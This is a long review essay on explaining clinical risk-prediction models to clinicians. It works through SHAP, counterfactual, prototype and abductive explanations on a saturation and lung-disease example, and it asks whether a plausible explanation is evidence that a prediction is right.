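Clinicians sometimes distrust how a model will use an entry even when the entry is correct. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. One clinician described entering an age of 70 for an 80-year-old who seemed unusually vital, to see how a fitter patient would respond to the planned treatment. This is reasonable, since age in a table is partly a proxy for frailty. But the prediction is then for a 70-year-old, and it's unclear whether a vital 80-year-old would do as well.

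The definition of the outcome a model predicts can include treatment. Haas and colleagues counted patients as decompensated if their medical record listed decompensation and staff had given them furosemide, a diuretic. By that definition, a patient whose doctor missed the decompensation would count as stable.

Finally, a clinician must still decide what to do after seeing a prediction, and the features that most affect the prediction may be irrelevant to that decision. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) gives age as an example. Highlighting age is useless if the clinician would do the same thing for a patient of any age, even if age strongly affects the score. A participant in the HIV study said, "I need something to intervene on," and added that the viral load (the amount of virus in the blood) already showed who was at risk.

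As a remedy, the same participant suggested showing how much each factor contributed to the predicted risk. If the tool put a patient's chance of failure at 67% and attributed 15 points of that to homelessness, a social worker could try to find the patient housing. Another participant said they would put the most effort into whichever problem contributed most. This is a reasonable way to want to use the tool, but feature attribution can't show how much an intervention would help. A score of 15 points for homelessness doesn't mean housing the patient would cut the risk by 15 points, or at all. To know that, someone would have to study what happens when similar patients get housing.

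### What clinicians say they want explanations for

In an early interview study, Tonekaboni and colleagues spoke to ten clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half of the ten were still in training. The researchers asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for cardiac arrest in a patient they hadn't been worried about, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a high-risk score for a patient who looked well.

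The participants mainly saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions, for example to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables had driven the prediction, especially when it conflicted with their own judgment. They could accept a model that sometimes failed if it was clear why it failed.

A doctor who acts on the cardiac arrest alarm can justify the decision to a colleague by pointing to the listed features. But the doctor could do this whether the alarm was true or false, so it doesn't show whether the decision was right.

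The HIV study is more specific about when people would look at an explanation. One participant said that they might open it if the model's risk level differed from their own impression, and probably wouldn't bother if the two matched. Wu and colleagues treat this as the general pattern, but they quote only this participant saying it. The participant was also predicting their own behaviour, not disagreeing with a working model, because the risk levels on the mock-up were fixed illustrations. If the prediction is right, clinicians will tend not to read the explanation when they and the model have made the same mistake.

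Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians, from general practice to surgery, for 30 minutes each, using a toy example. The participants liked feature scores because they could read them at a glance. But for decisions with many factors, one found the scores almost "not believable", and another wondered whether it could be that simple. Their doubt seems reasonable, since a SHAP chart presents even a complicated model as a simple sum.

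Counterfactuals raised the question of why a clinician should look at one particular hypothetical patient when there are endless others. Usually an algorithm picked that patient as the closest by some mathematical measure of distance, but that measure may have little to do with which patients a clinician would call similar.

Rules reminded the Dutch clinicians of how they make decisions, though some thought a long set of rules would be too much to use on the spot. The German participants' rule used only two lab values, and ten of the 15 found it too simple or thought it added little. "I already knew that," said the internist. An explanation that closely matches a clinician's reasoning may not tell the clinician anything new.

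A survey by Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, shows how easily an explanation that matches clinicians' thinking can be mistaken for an accurate one. The model in the survey reads admission notes, so the evidence is about text rather than tables. Of 32 US clinicians, mostly nurses, 14 said that the words highlighted by one method matched their own thinking. Hou and Wang coded such comments under the theme "Explanation is accurate". But the match shows only that the clinicians would have picked out similar words, and the model may have relied on others.

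Interviews and surveys like these are good for finding out what clinicians look for and what they misread. If six of 15 people misread a table, the table has a problem, even if the proportion would differ elsewhere. But the samples are too small and self-selected to show how common a need is. Only eight of the 26 invited clinicians took part in the Dutch interviews that Mingels and colleagues reanalysed, and most of the Toronto participants already knew something about clinical machine learning.

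The interviews also cannot show whether giving clinicians what they ask for would improve their decisions, because none of these studies compared decisions made with and without it. In the German study, two senior cardiologists had checked the case and its explanations for plausibility beforehand. This was sensible, but it gave participants little chance to show whether they would notice a misleading explanation.

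### Different clinicians, different questions

Script theory predicts that clinicians have different mental models of the same disease, which would make it harder for designers to fit explanations to them. Lubarsky and colleagues point out that each clinician builds scripts from their own training and patients, which would explain why experts often approach similar problems differently. Skill also varies from case to case, so the same doctor can be an expert on one patient and close to a novice on the next.

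What staff look for also depends on their role. In the HIV clinic, prescribers, nurses and pharmacists tended to look first for the viral load and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks. Prescribers especially wanted to know which variables lay behind a prediction, because they make the treatment decisions. Staff who coordinate care were more interested in pictures they could show patients. *Illness scripts in nursing* quotes a definition of nurses' reasoning that includes weighing alternative actions. That fits the nurse in the opening scene, who doesn't need a diagnosis to decide whether to call a doctor.

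The evidence on seniority is thinner. In Toronto, the clinicians who compared a good system to a senior colleague who spots every sign were mostly junior. In Germany, a cardiologist with 36 years' experience said that experienced colleagues would prefer to see more data than the two-value rule offered. But another, with 40 years' experience, thought the same rule would be useful in a field they didn't know well. This suggests familiarity with the disease may matter more than years of practice. Familiarity with the tool may matter too. In an Australian study of AI alerts, Rahman (2026) and co-authors found that explanations were important for initial trust but became less so with use.

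The same clinician may want different explanations for different tasks. The Toronto clinicians thought that seeing similar past patients could help with a difficult diagnosis, but not in intensive care or the emergency department, where there is no time to study them. One German cardiologist complained that the rule's risk band, 67% to 100%, was too wide to show which patient to see first. Another could imagine including the rule in a discharge letter to a general practitioner.

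Mingels and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of information would suit every clinician. That is probably right about the details, but some requests recur. About half of the clinicians interviewed by Röber and colleagues brought up the model's background without being asked, including the data used to train it and how developers had tested it. Participants in that study and the Toronto study also wanted to know how certain the model's prediction was for the individual patient.

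## What would a context-dependent explanation have to contain?

The cardiologists who asked for trajectories and starting values were already looking at a local explanation, which is made for a single patient. A context-dependent explanation also shows how the meaning of a finding changes with the patient's other conditions, treatment, history and setting. Even a correctly calculated local explanation can fail to show this, as a model with two inputs illustrates.

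### Low oxygen in a patient with lung disease

Imagine a model that predicts deterioration from two yes-or-no inputs: low oxygen saturation (too little oxygen in the blood) and chronic lung disease. It predicts these risks:

| | No chronic lung disease | Chronic lung disease |
|---|---|---|
| Normal saturation | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Low saturation | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The pattern is crude but medically reasonable. Some people with severe lung disease live with an oxygen saturation that would be alarming in anyone else, so a low reading may be normal for them.

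Suppose that 20% of patients have low saturation and 10% have lung disease, and that the two are independent, which keeps the sums simple. Partial dependence gives the global effect of low saturation, which is the average prediction with everyone's saturation set to low, minus the average with everyone's set to normal:

$$(0.9 \times 0.50 + 0.1 \times 0.20) - (0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.20) = 0.47 - 0.11 = +0.36$$

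On average, then, low saturation adds 36 percentage points of risk. For a patient with lung disease it adds nothing.

A local explanation ought to pick this up. Take a patient who has both low saturation and lung disease, with a predicted risk of 0.20. SHAP scores each feature with the Shapley formula, which Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, give in essentially this form:

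$$\phi_j = \sum_{W} \frac{|W|!\,(p-|W|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(W \cup \{j\}) - v(W)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set $W$ of features that excludes feature $j$. The term $v(W)$ is the average prediction when the features in $W$ have this patient's values and the rest vary as they do across the population. The bracket is the change in that average when feature $j$ is added to $W$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $W$ come before $j$. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, define the score as the average of this change over all orderings.

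The calculation needs four averages. With nothing known about the patient, the average prediction is $0.8 \times 0.11 + 0.2 \times 0.47 = 0.182$, the baseline. With only the low saturation known it is 0.47, with only the lung disease known it is 0.20, and with both known it is 0.20. Two features can come in two orders:

| Order | Change from low saturation | Change from lung disease |
|---|---|---|
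| Saturation first | 0.47 − 0.182 = +0.288 | 0.20 − 0.47 = −0.270 |
| Lung disease first | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 | 0.20 − 0.182 = +0.018 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | +0.144 | −0.126 |

The scores correctly sum to the prediction: 0.182 + 0.144 − 0.126 = 0.20. But the nurse now sees low saturation at the top of the list, apparently adding 14 percentage points of risk, even though this patient's prediction would still be exactly 0.20 with a normal reading. The whole +0.144 comes from the ordering in which saturation enters first, when the calculation still treats the patient as someone who probably has healthy lungs.

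A second patient, who has lung disease and normal saturation, also has a predicted risk of 0.20, but the same calculation gives −0.036 for saturation and +0.054 for lung disease. The charts therefore show lung disease lowering the first patient's risk and raising the second's, even though both patients have the disease and the same predicted risk.

What the chart leaves out is the interaction, the amount by which lung disease changes the effect of low saturation:

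$$(0.20 - 0.20) - (0.50 - 0.10) = -0.40$$

A list with one number per feature can include saturation and lung disease, but it can't show how they interact. Real models have interactions too. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict death over twenty years on data from 14,407 Americans, and found that a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more at younger ages.

### When the inputs are related

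Lung disease lowers saturation, so the two aren't independent. Suppose instead that half of the patients with lung disease have low saturation, with the overall rates unchanged. Then a quarter of the patients with low saturation have lung disease. In this case, "only the saturation is known" could mean two things.

The interventional version sets saturation to low and draws lung disease from the whole population, where 10% have it, so the average prediction is still 0.47. The conditional version averages only over people with low saturation, of whom 25% have lung disease, and gives 0.425. The baseline is 0.17 in both versions. With the same model and data, low saturation scores +0.150 for our patient in the interventional version and +0.128 in the conditional version. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features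 are independent.

The choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values can determine whether an input the model ignores gets credit for a prediction. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses the example of a model that returns its first input and ignores its second. If each input is 1 in half of patients, the two match in 90% of patients, and both are 1 for this patient, then the interventional version gives the first input a score of 0.5 and the second zero. The conditional version gives them 0.3 and 0.2. On a ward, the conditional version could list blood urea as a reason for a prediction that used only creatinine.

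The interventional version is also flawed because it tests the model on combinations of values unlike those it learned from, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. Neither version solves the problem in the example, because both give a positive score to a saturation reading that made no difference to this patient's prediction.

### Six requirements

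The example, together with what clinicians asked for in interviews, suggests six things that a context-dependent explanation should contain.

**Effects given the patient's other conditions and treatment.** For the patient above, the explanation might read "low saturation: no effect, given lung disease". Treatment matters just as much, since a saturation of 93% is more worrying in someone already on a lot of oxygen than in someone breathing room air. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes AICare, a tool tried in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Its clinical partners stressed that creatinine might be irrelevant at a patient's baseline but critical during a flare-up. AICare therefore computes each feature's importance from the patient's whole record, and the weights can change from visit to visit. This improves on a fixed ranking,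 but a higher weight for creatinine doesn't by itself show which part of the record raised it.

*Before the Clinic* (2025) argues that explanations of time-series predictions must capture how changes in the patient's state influence the output. Scoring each measurement separately isn't enough. Brown and colleagues explained a deterioration model to clinicians using a score for each feature at each time point. The oxygen delivered 26 hours after admission has a score, but the rise since the morning doesn't. Someone has to define that rise as a quantity before any method can score it.

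One attempt, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), looks for groups of variables that change together over 48 hours of intensive care. The evidence that this helps comes from language models, not clinicians, writing and judging the explanations. The language model writing the explanations received the full table of raw values whichever method it was describing, so it could have mentioned trends that the prediction model never used.

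A context-dependent explanation would have to state its **comparison group**, because every attribution is relative to something. Sarpong and Commey list "Compared to what?" among the choices a study should report. Brown and colleagues compared each patient with the median of 100 randomly chosen training cases. *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026), a critical-care paper, uses the average of the whole cohort. Both choices are defensible, but a clinician who sees "+14 points" can't tell which one was used.

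The choice of baseline can change the answer. If we compare our patient only with others who have lung disease, the baseline becomes 0.20 and low saturation gets a score of zero without an interaction term. A third option is to compare the patient with their own past, as one cardiologist told Haas and colleagues.

A context-dependent explanation would have to include why someone ordered a test, or why its result is missing. *Feature importance analysis for patient management decisions* (2026) analysed the records of 4,486 patients after heart surgery and found that a fairly simple summary of a patient's state over time was often enough to predict lab orders and medication decisions well. So if an explanation lists "lactate: +6 points", the clinician needs to know whether the points come from the value or from the suspicion that led somebody to order the test. If they come from the suspicion,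 a doctor who treats them as independent confirmation counts the staff's worry twice. A lactate result may also be missing because the patient looked well or because the sample got lost, and the table seldom has a column for the reason.

The same lab test can have different names in different datasets. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) gives the example of "serum creatinine" in one dataset and "creatinine level" in another. Some newer models read the column names and can connect the two. Units can also differ, and confusing them is dangerous. A creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL is about 106 µmol/L, and a clinician can only catch a mix-up if the explanation shows the units.

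Settings also differ in which tests are available. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) compares models that use full hospital data with models restricted to what staff could measure quickly in a mass-casualty incident. Oxygen, breathing and responsiveness had the largest SHAP values in all of them, which is reassuring about using such a model where there is no laboratory. But when an explanation doesn't list lactate, it should make clear whether lactate was normal, never measured, or not an input to the model.

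**The user's role and decision.** In the study by Brown and colleagues, physicians rated explanations as more important after seeing some, while nurses' ratings didn't change. The researchers suggest that nurses follow protocols more closely, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do next. Most participants also wanted short explanations, with 30 of 39 preferring the few most important features to the full list and 32 of 38 preferring a short rule. That preference conflicts with the other five requirements, which all add information. What to leave out has to depend on the user's decision. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor may need only one piece of context, that this patient's saturation is at its usual level.

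### How the candidate methods do

The two-input model makes a convenient first test because we know the right answer: given this patient's lung disease, the saturation makes no difference.

| Method | Result for the patient with low saturation and lung disease |
|---|---|
| SHAP values | Low saturation +0.144, lung disease −0.126 |
| SHAP interaction values | Low saturation +0.288, lung disease +0.018, the pair −0.288 |
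| Regional effects | Low saturation has no effect among patients with lung disease |
| Counterfactual | Normal saturation changes nothing; a risk of 0.10 also requires having no lung disease |
| Similar patients or prototypes | Depends on how the software measures similarity |
| Abductive explanation | Lung disease alone is enough for a prediction of 0.20 |

**Interaction values** give each pair of features its own score. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) splits a pair's effect equally between the two features, here −0.144 each, and subtracts that share from a feature's ordinary SHAP value to get its main effect. For saturation, the main effect is 0.144 − (−0.144) = 0.288. The pair's total is −0.288 rather than −0.40 because the method measures from the population average, and some people in that population already have low saturation or lung disease.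 These values are exact, but the clinician has to add +0.288 and −0.288 to see that the saturation didn't matter.

The model that Brown and colleagues used has 55 features, which form 1,485 pairs. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that computing interaction values by sampling for their kidney disease data, which has 333 features, would take more than three years of processor time, compared with almost two days for ordinary SHAP values. Their faster algorithm solves this problem for models made of decision trees, but someone would still have to read 1,485 numbers. Pairs may not be enough either, because the meaning of a saturation reading can depend on both lung disease and oxygen treatment. Covering interactions among three features would mean considering 26,235 triples.

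**Regional effects** replace one global curve with several, each for a group of patients in whom the feature has a similar effect. The method of Herbinger and colleagues computes the feature's effect for each individual, tries splitting the data on other features, keeps the split that makes the effects within each group most alike, and repeats. In our example, the effect of low saturation is 0.40 for 90% of patients and zero for the other 10%. One split on lung disease removes all the variation, so the result can be stated in a sentence that a clinician could use.

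Real data need more splits, and the groups shrink quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions would divide the 284,302 admissions used to train Brown and colleagues' model into 1,024 groups, with an average of 278 admissions each. If 5% of patients deteriorate, that is about 14 events per group, and many of the rarer combinations would have none. A regional effect may still describe the model accurately in such a group, but the model had very little data to learn from there. Herbinger and colleagues also warn that with many features a user could face hundreds of plots, and they propose filtering the features first.

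**Counterfactuals** need constraints, because an unconstrained search looks for any change that alters the output. In *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI*, Bezerra, Viana and colleagues (2026) generated explanations for all 22,000 possible combinations of inputs to the Framingham score, a points table for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They sensibly stopped the software from changing a patient's age or sex, but they did not constrain whether the patient was taking blood pressure medication, and this changed in 31% of the counterfactuals for patients at moderate or high risk.

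In the men's table, a treated man gets two more points than an untreated man with the same blood pressure. The only change in treatment status that lowers a man's score is therefore stopping the drug. The extra points make sense for prediction, because people on treatment have usually had high blood pressure for some time, but they would be terrible advice.

Adequate constraints would specify which features can change, in which direction, how fast, and which must change together. These constraints come from medical knowledge, not from the model. Borrowing real values only partly helps. Brown and colleagues created counterfactuals by replacing a patient's heart rate or blood pressure series with another patient's, so each borrowed series was realistic, but the resulting combination might not be.

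**Similar patients** offer context without scores. Sheng and colleagues describe interfaces that show past cases with similar test results, or cases that ended in a different diagnosis. But patients who look similar can have very different predicted risks. A past patient could match ours on 54 of 55 columns and differ only in having no lung disease. By most distance measures the two would match almost perfectly, but their predicted risks would be 0.50 and 0.20.

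**Prototypes** are a more selective version of the same idea. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, distinguish two kinds. A whole exemplar is a complete record that represents its class well, such as that of a typical patient who deteriorated. A prototypical part is a small group of features with a range for each. In their example, a property that has at least 250 square metres, is within two kilometres of the centre and was built since 2020 is a "luxury property". A clinical equivalent might combine chronic lung disease, an oxygen saturation between 88% and 92% and a steady breathing rate, which a doctor would recognise as stable lung disease.

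They connect this to illness scripts, which I think fits well. A part like that keeps the saturation and the lung disease together, which the SHAP chart failed to do. But their position paper reports no new experiment, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet got prototypical parts to work well on tables in general. Columns, unlike pixels, have no natural neighbours, and they mix numbers with categories. Whole exemplars are available now, but they can expose real patients' records, and a reader has to go through them column by column. Methods that perform well also tend to produce too many prototypes.

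Karolczak and Stefanowski hope a prototype that conflicts with the user's own understanding will make the user stop and think. It might, but the user studies they cite in favour of examples used images, text and audio, so it is still a guess that this would work for a clinician reading a table of lab results.

**Abductive explanations** are minimal sets of findings that guarantee the output. The rules in Brown and colleagues' study were similar, but they only made a different output unlikely. The basic procedure is to remove one finding at a time, check whether the others still guarantee the same output, and leave the finding out if they do.

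Bezerra and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old man with diabetes, a systolic pressure of 170 and a cholesterol of 283. His abductive explanation contains his age, blood pressure and diabetes. His cholesterol adds more points than either his blood pressure or his diabetes, but it isn't in the explanation, because the other three findings put him in the high-risk category whatever his cholesterol is. Similarly, lung disease alone determines our patient's prediction, so saturation isn't in the explanation.

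A minimal explanation can still be long. About 78% of the Framingham explanations needed five or more of the score's eight features. A patient can also have several minimal sets of features, and a display that shows one may hide the others.

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use abductive explanations to check models against critical symptoms, findings that are each enough for a positive diagnosis. For each patient with the critical symptom, they test whether the model's diagnosis would still follow from the patient's other findings. If it would, they count the case as misaligned. Three simple models classified every critical case correctly on both a breast tumour dataset and a heart disease dataset. On the breast data, however, even the best model was misaligned in about 86% of the critical cases. On the heart data, misalignment ranged from under 6% to about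 14%.

The test is neat, but the clinical results are shaky. Sonna and Grastien found the critical symptoms by searching the training data for combinations that occur only in positive cases, rather than getting them from a clinician, and such a search can turn up coincidences. The breast cancer labels may also be reversed. Sonna and Grastien report 357 positive cases among 569 tumours, but 357 is the number of benign tumours in that dataset. If the labels are reversed, their "critical symptom" of cancer is a sign that the tumour is benign.

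The strict test can also reject sensible models. When several columns measure roughly the same thing, a model can reach the same diagnosis in several ways, and relying on more than one of them is not necessarily bad reasoning. Sonna and Grastien propose a looser version that requires at least one of the explanations to contain the critical symptom.

An older approach meets more of the six requirements than most of these. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explain a model that predicts whether an injured patient's blood will fail to clot. A Bayesian network uses arrows to show which variables influence which, and attaches probabilities to these links. The explanation starts by stating that this patient is 8.7 times more likely to have the problem than an average trauma patient. It then separates the findings that support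 the prediction, such as bleeding in the chest and a high-energy injury, from those that count against it, such as the absence of a pelvic fracture. Finally, it gives the intermediate states that connect the findings to the outcome, here tissue injury and poor blood flow to the tissues, which nobody measured directly.

Kyrimi and colleagues rank a finding by removing it and measuring how far the prediction moves. This gives the right answer for our patient, since removing the saturation reading leaves the risk at 0.20. Like permutation importance, it would work less well when two tests carry the same information. A larger limitation is that the method needs a network whose arrows make medical sense, because otherwise the intermediate states would mean nothing to a doctor. Most hospital models have no such structure.

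### Context that the model never had

Now suppose the hospital's table has no column for chronic lung disease. If the four risks in the first table are the true ones, and saturation and lung disease are independent, the best prediction a model can make for anyone with low saturation is that group's average risk, 0.47. Our patient therefore gets 0.47 instead of 0.20. A faithful explanation attributes the whole rise from 0.182, about 29 percentage points, to low saturation, which is now a correct account of the model.

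None of the methods above can find the mistake, just as a plot couldn't reveal home oxygen use that the table didn't record. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* points out that explanations of a biased or misspecified model will reflect its faults. Even with the lung disease column included, no explanation could show whether the 0.20 is low because these patients are used to low oxygen or because staff treat them early, as happened with the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

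One remedy is to add the missing column, which works if the hospital records the information reliably and enough patients have the condition. The other is to put the context next to the prediction. *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023) tries this for type 2 diabetes, drawing on authoritative medical sources that the prediction model doesn't use.

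The second remedy can help a clinician a great deal, as long as the screen keeps the model's output separate from the patient's background. If it shows "risk 47%, mainly low saturation" and separately "chronic lung disease, usual saturation 89%", the nurse can see that the model didn't account for the lung disease and can discount the risk estimate. If software blends both into one fluent paragraph, the nurse may assume that the estimate already accounts for the disease and leave it unchanged. Language models make this blending easy. The critical-care paper that compares patients with the cohort average has GPT-4o write its summaries in the role of a critical care physician, and Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that such models can produce plausible justifications with no basis in what the prediction model computed.

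## Is a plausible explanation evidence that a prediction is right?

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the prediction model computes, and its plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a clinician. Attribution methods and language models can both give explanations that are plausible but not faithful.

The asthma curve was faithful, since it was part of the additive model itself, but no doctor would have found it plausible.

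A LIME explanation could be plausible without being faithful, because the feature weights it lists come from a simple model that stands in for the one being explained. *Explainability in action* tested how often this simple model put patients in the same class as the random forest that LIME was explaining. In tabular data on diabetic eye disease, the two models agreed for only 54% of patients. For the other 46%, LIME's list came from a model that predicted the opposite class. No clinician rated these lists, but the mismatch would be hard to spot because each list names real columns from the patient's record.

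SHAP scored almost perfectly on the same test because its values are designed to add up to the forest's prediction. This is a weak guarantee, since the values also added up for the patient with lung disease, whose low saturation got a large score even though it made no difference.

### How much should plausibility raise confidence?

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and plausible explanations accompany 90% of its right predictions. That sounds like a good reason to believe a prediction with a plausible explanation. But it depends on how often wrong predictions come with plausible explanations too. Bayes' rule combines the two rates:

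$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{plausible}) = \frac{P(\text{plausible} \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(\text{plausible} \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right}) + P(\text{plausible} \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}$$

Here is the calculation for 1,000 predictions. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Plausible explanations accompany 80% of wrong predictions | Plausible explanations accompany 30% of wrong predictions |
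|---|---|---|
| Right, plausible explanation | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong, plausible explanation | 160 | 60 |
| **Chance of being right if plausible** | **82%** | **92%** |
| Right, implausible explanation | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong, implausible explanation | 40 | 140 |
| **Chance of being right if implausible** | **67%** | **36%** |

An explanation is evidence only to the extent that it looks different when the model is wrong. In the 80% case, seeing a plausible explanation raises the probability that the prediction is right from 80% to about 82%, which hardly justifies the time spent reading it. In the 30% case, the probability rises to about 92%. With the same explanations and eCARTv5's hit rate of 14.2%, the probability that an alert is true would rise to about 16% in the first case and 33% in the second.

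In the 80% case, a clinician who rejects predictions with odd explanations would throw out twice as many right predictions as wrong ones (last row).

A local explanation is computed from the patient's row and the model, so it contains no new measurement of the patient that could show whether the prediction is right. It can still reveal a bad input, such as a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms. But some errors don't show up in the explanation, as when the model predicts that a patient with fast breathing and a fast heart rate will deteriorate and the patient gets better.

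None of the clinical studies described so far measured how often plausible explanations accompany wrong predictions, so nobody can say which column of the table a real hospital model is closer to.

### Different methods, different explanations

Explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which median rank correlations between methods were below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means two methods rank the features identically, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

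*Explainability in action* measured how well LIME and SHAP agreed when explaining the same random forest on four healthcare tables. The average correlation between their top-ranked features was 0.66 on the best table, 0.46 on one about caesarean sections, 0.16 on one about breast cancer, and 0.08 on one about diabetic eye disease. On the eye disease table, the methods agreed well for some patients and gave nearly opposite rankings for others.

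Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only when the methods use the same baseline and handle missing features the same way, because otherwise they compute different quantities. They suggest checking those settings first, then measuring each method's approximation error, and reporting a disagreement as real only if it remains after both checks. This is good advice for researchers, but it doesn't help a nurse who sees a single list headed "main reasons" and can't tell which quantity it shows.

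Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, used models that predicted whether a patient on an Australian hospital ward would set off a "red flag" alert in the next eight hours. Unusually, they could check the explanations, because the hospital's system recorded which vital sign set off each alert. For correctly predicted red flags, the top feature in the explanation matched that vital sign in 48% of cases for SHAP on a boosted-tree model, and in 69% and 73% for two methods applied to a neural network. When they left out cases where the top feature was administrative, usually the length of stay, the match rate rose to between 75% and 80%.

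This is a useful test, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. If the boosted trees relied on length of stay, an explanation that puts it first is faithful but still counts as a miss. The test also can't show whether explanations look different when the model is wrong, because a false alarm has no trigger to match.

Brankovic and colleagues also report that the methods agreed on the top feature in 84% of cases, on the top two in 20%, and on the top three in under 3%. Some of the disagreement must come from comparing different models. But the 84% is hard to reconcile with their other results. An administrative feature came first in 37% of the boosted-tree explanations but in only 2.7% of those from one of the neural network methods. If both were applied to the same patients, they could agree on the top feature for at most about two-thirds of them.

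SHAP and LIME can agree fully on how a model reached a wrong prediction for a patient, because both query the same model. Their agreement is therefore reassuring about the explanation but not about the prediction. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations on credit and weather data, treats agreement between methods as a practical sign of robustness.

Even a single method can give different explanations depending on how the data is encoded. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied this with US census data in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. For one person's income prediction, age ranked as the most important feature. When they grouped ages into 12 bands and left the model unchanged, age fell to fifth place. When they retrained the model on banded ages, age moved by as many as 20 places for some people.

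In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran a more controlled version with 120 people from an older census dataset, a fixed random forest and six ways of banding age. SHAP and LIME both use random sampling, so Patel first measured how much their results varied between identical runs. The SHAP score for age changed by more than this random variation in all six conditions, but the LIME score did so in only two. Depending on the banding, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP score for age while their predicted class stayed the same.

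But the order of the features barely changed, and the top three were typically the same. Patel also shows that, for SHAP, banding ages is mathematically the same as replacing each age with the midpoint of its band, so some of the change is a correct response to a different input. If the same holds for vital signs, banding should have fairly little effect on a display that only names the top three features, but it may alter one that shows the size of each contribution.

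The larger problem for a hospital is that somebody has to choose the method and the encoding. If a design team tries several and keeps the one whose lists clinicians like best, plausible lists will accompany more of the right predictions and, unless someone checks, more of the wrong ones too. A plausible list could then easily become weaker evidence that a prediction is right, even though clinicians like the lists more.

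### What intensive-care clinicians made of conflicting explanations

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked clinicians about conflicting explanations. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for 45 to 60 minutes each. Nine worked with adults, four with children and one with newborns. Half had more than 20 years' experience.

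Each participant saw a prototype of a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger an early warning score. The screen showed a list of patients at risk, the selected patient's vital signs over the last 24 hours, and the three main factors behind the prediction according to each of two explanation methods. There were two patients, both real cases from the data used to develop the model:

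- For one patient, the top factor from Method 1 was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm. None of the three factors from Method 2 matched it.
- For the other patient, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but ranked it differently.

The conflicts didn't bother the participants much, as long as the alert was accurate. Three said different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision, and a senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often support the same conclusion. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. If the tool raised an alert, even with a poor explanation, one nurse would "probably always take that seriously" and then work out what was wrong with the patient.

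Twelve of the 14 also said that agreement with their own thinking builds trust. A neonatal doctor preferred Method 2 because "it fits with my ground truth". It is unclear from the quotation which patient the doctor meant. If it was the patient whose trigger Method 2 missed, the doctor preferred the explanation that was further from what happened.

The nurse can sensibly respond to an alert by going to look at the patient, without settling which explanation is better. But "provided the alert was accurate" is a large condition, because nobody at the bedside yet knows whether the alert is accurate, and the explanation was supposed to help them judge that.

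The study can't show whether it would help, because both alerts were correct. Rahman and colleagues chose them deliberately, partly to see whether clinicians would dismiss a correct prediction because of a flawed explanation. That was a reasonable question, but the design leaves open whether participants would have found the explanation of a false alarm any less convincing. The counts also record how many people raised a theme in conversation, not how many would have agreed with it if asked.

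### Believing the familiar and rejecting the strange

Confirmation bias is the tendency to believe things more readily when they fit what one already thinks. Suppose a doctor who suspects a chest infection sees an alert for deterioration, and the explanation lists fast breathing and a high temperature first. This fits the suspicion, so the doctor becomes more confident in both the alert and the diagnosis. But the model predicted only deterioration, and the same two findings would also top the list if the patient had a blood clot in the lung.

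The bias is most harmful when the clinician and the model are likely to make the same mistakes. A model trained on clinicians' diagnoses will tend to repeat their errors, and its explanations will look most plausible to clinicians who make the same errors. Measuring how often this happens in practice requires experiments with wrong predictions.

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct prediction because the pattern behind it is unfamiliar. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes a comparison of models for predicting death in intensive care. The models predicted well, but in several cases the influence of individual features didn't match common medical theory.

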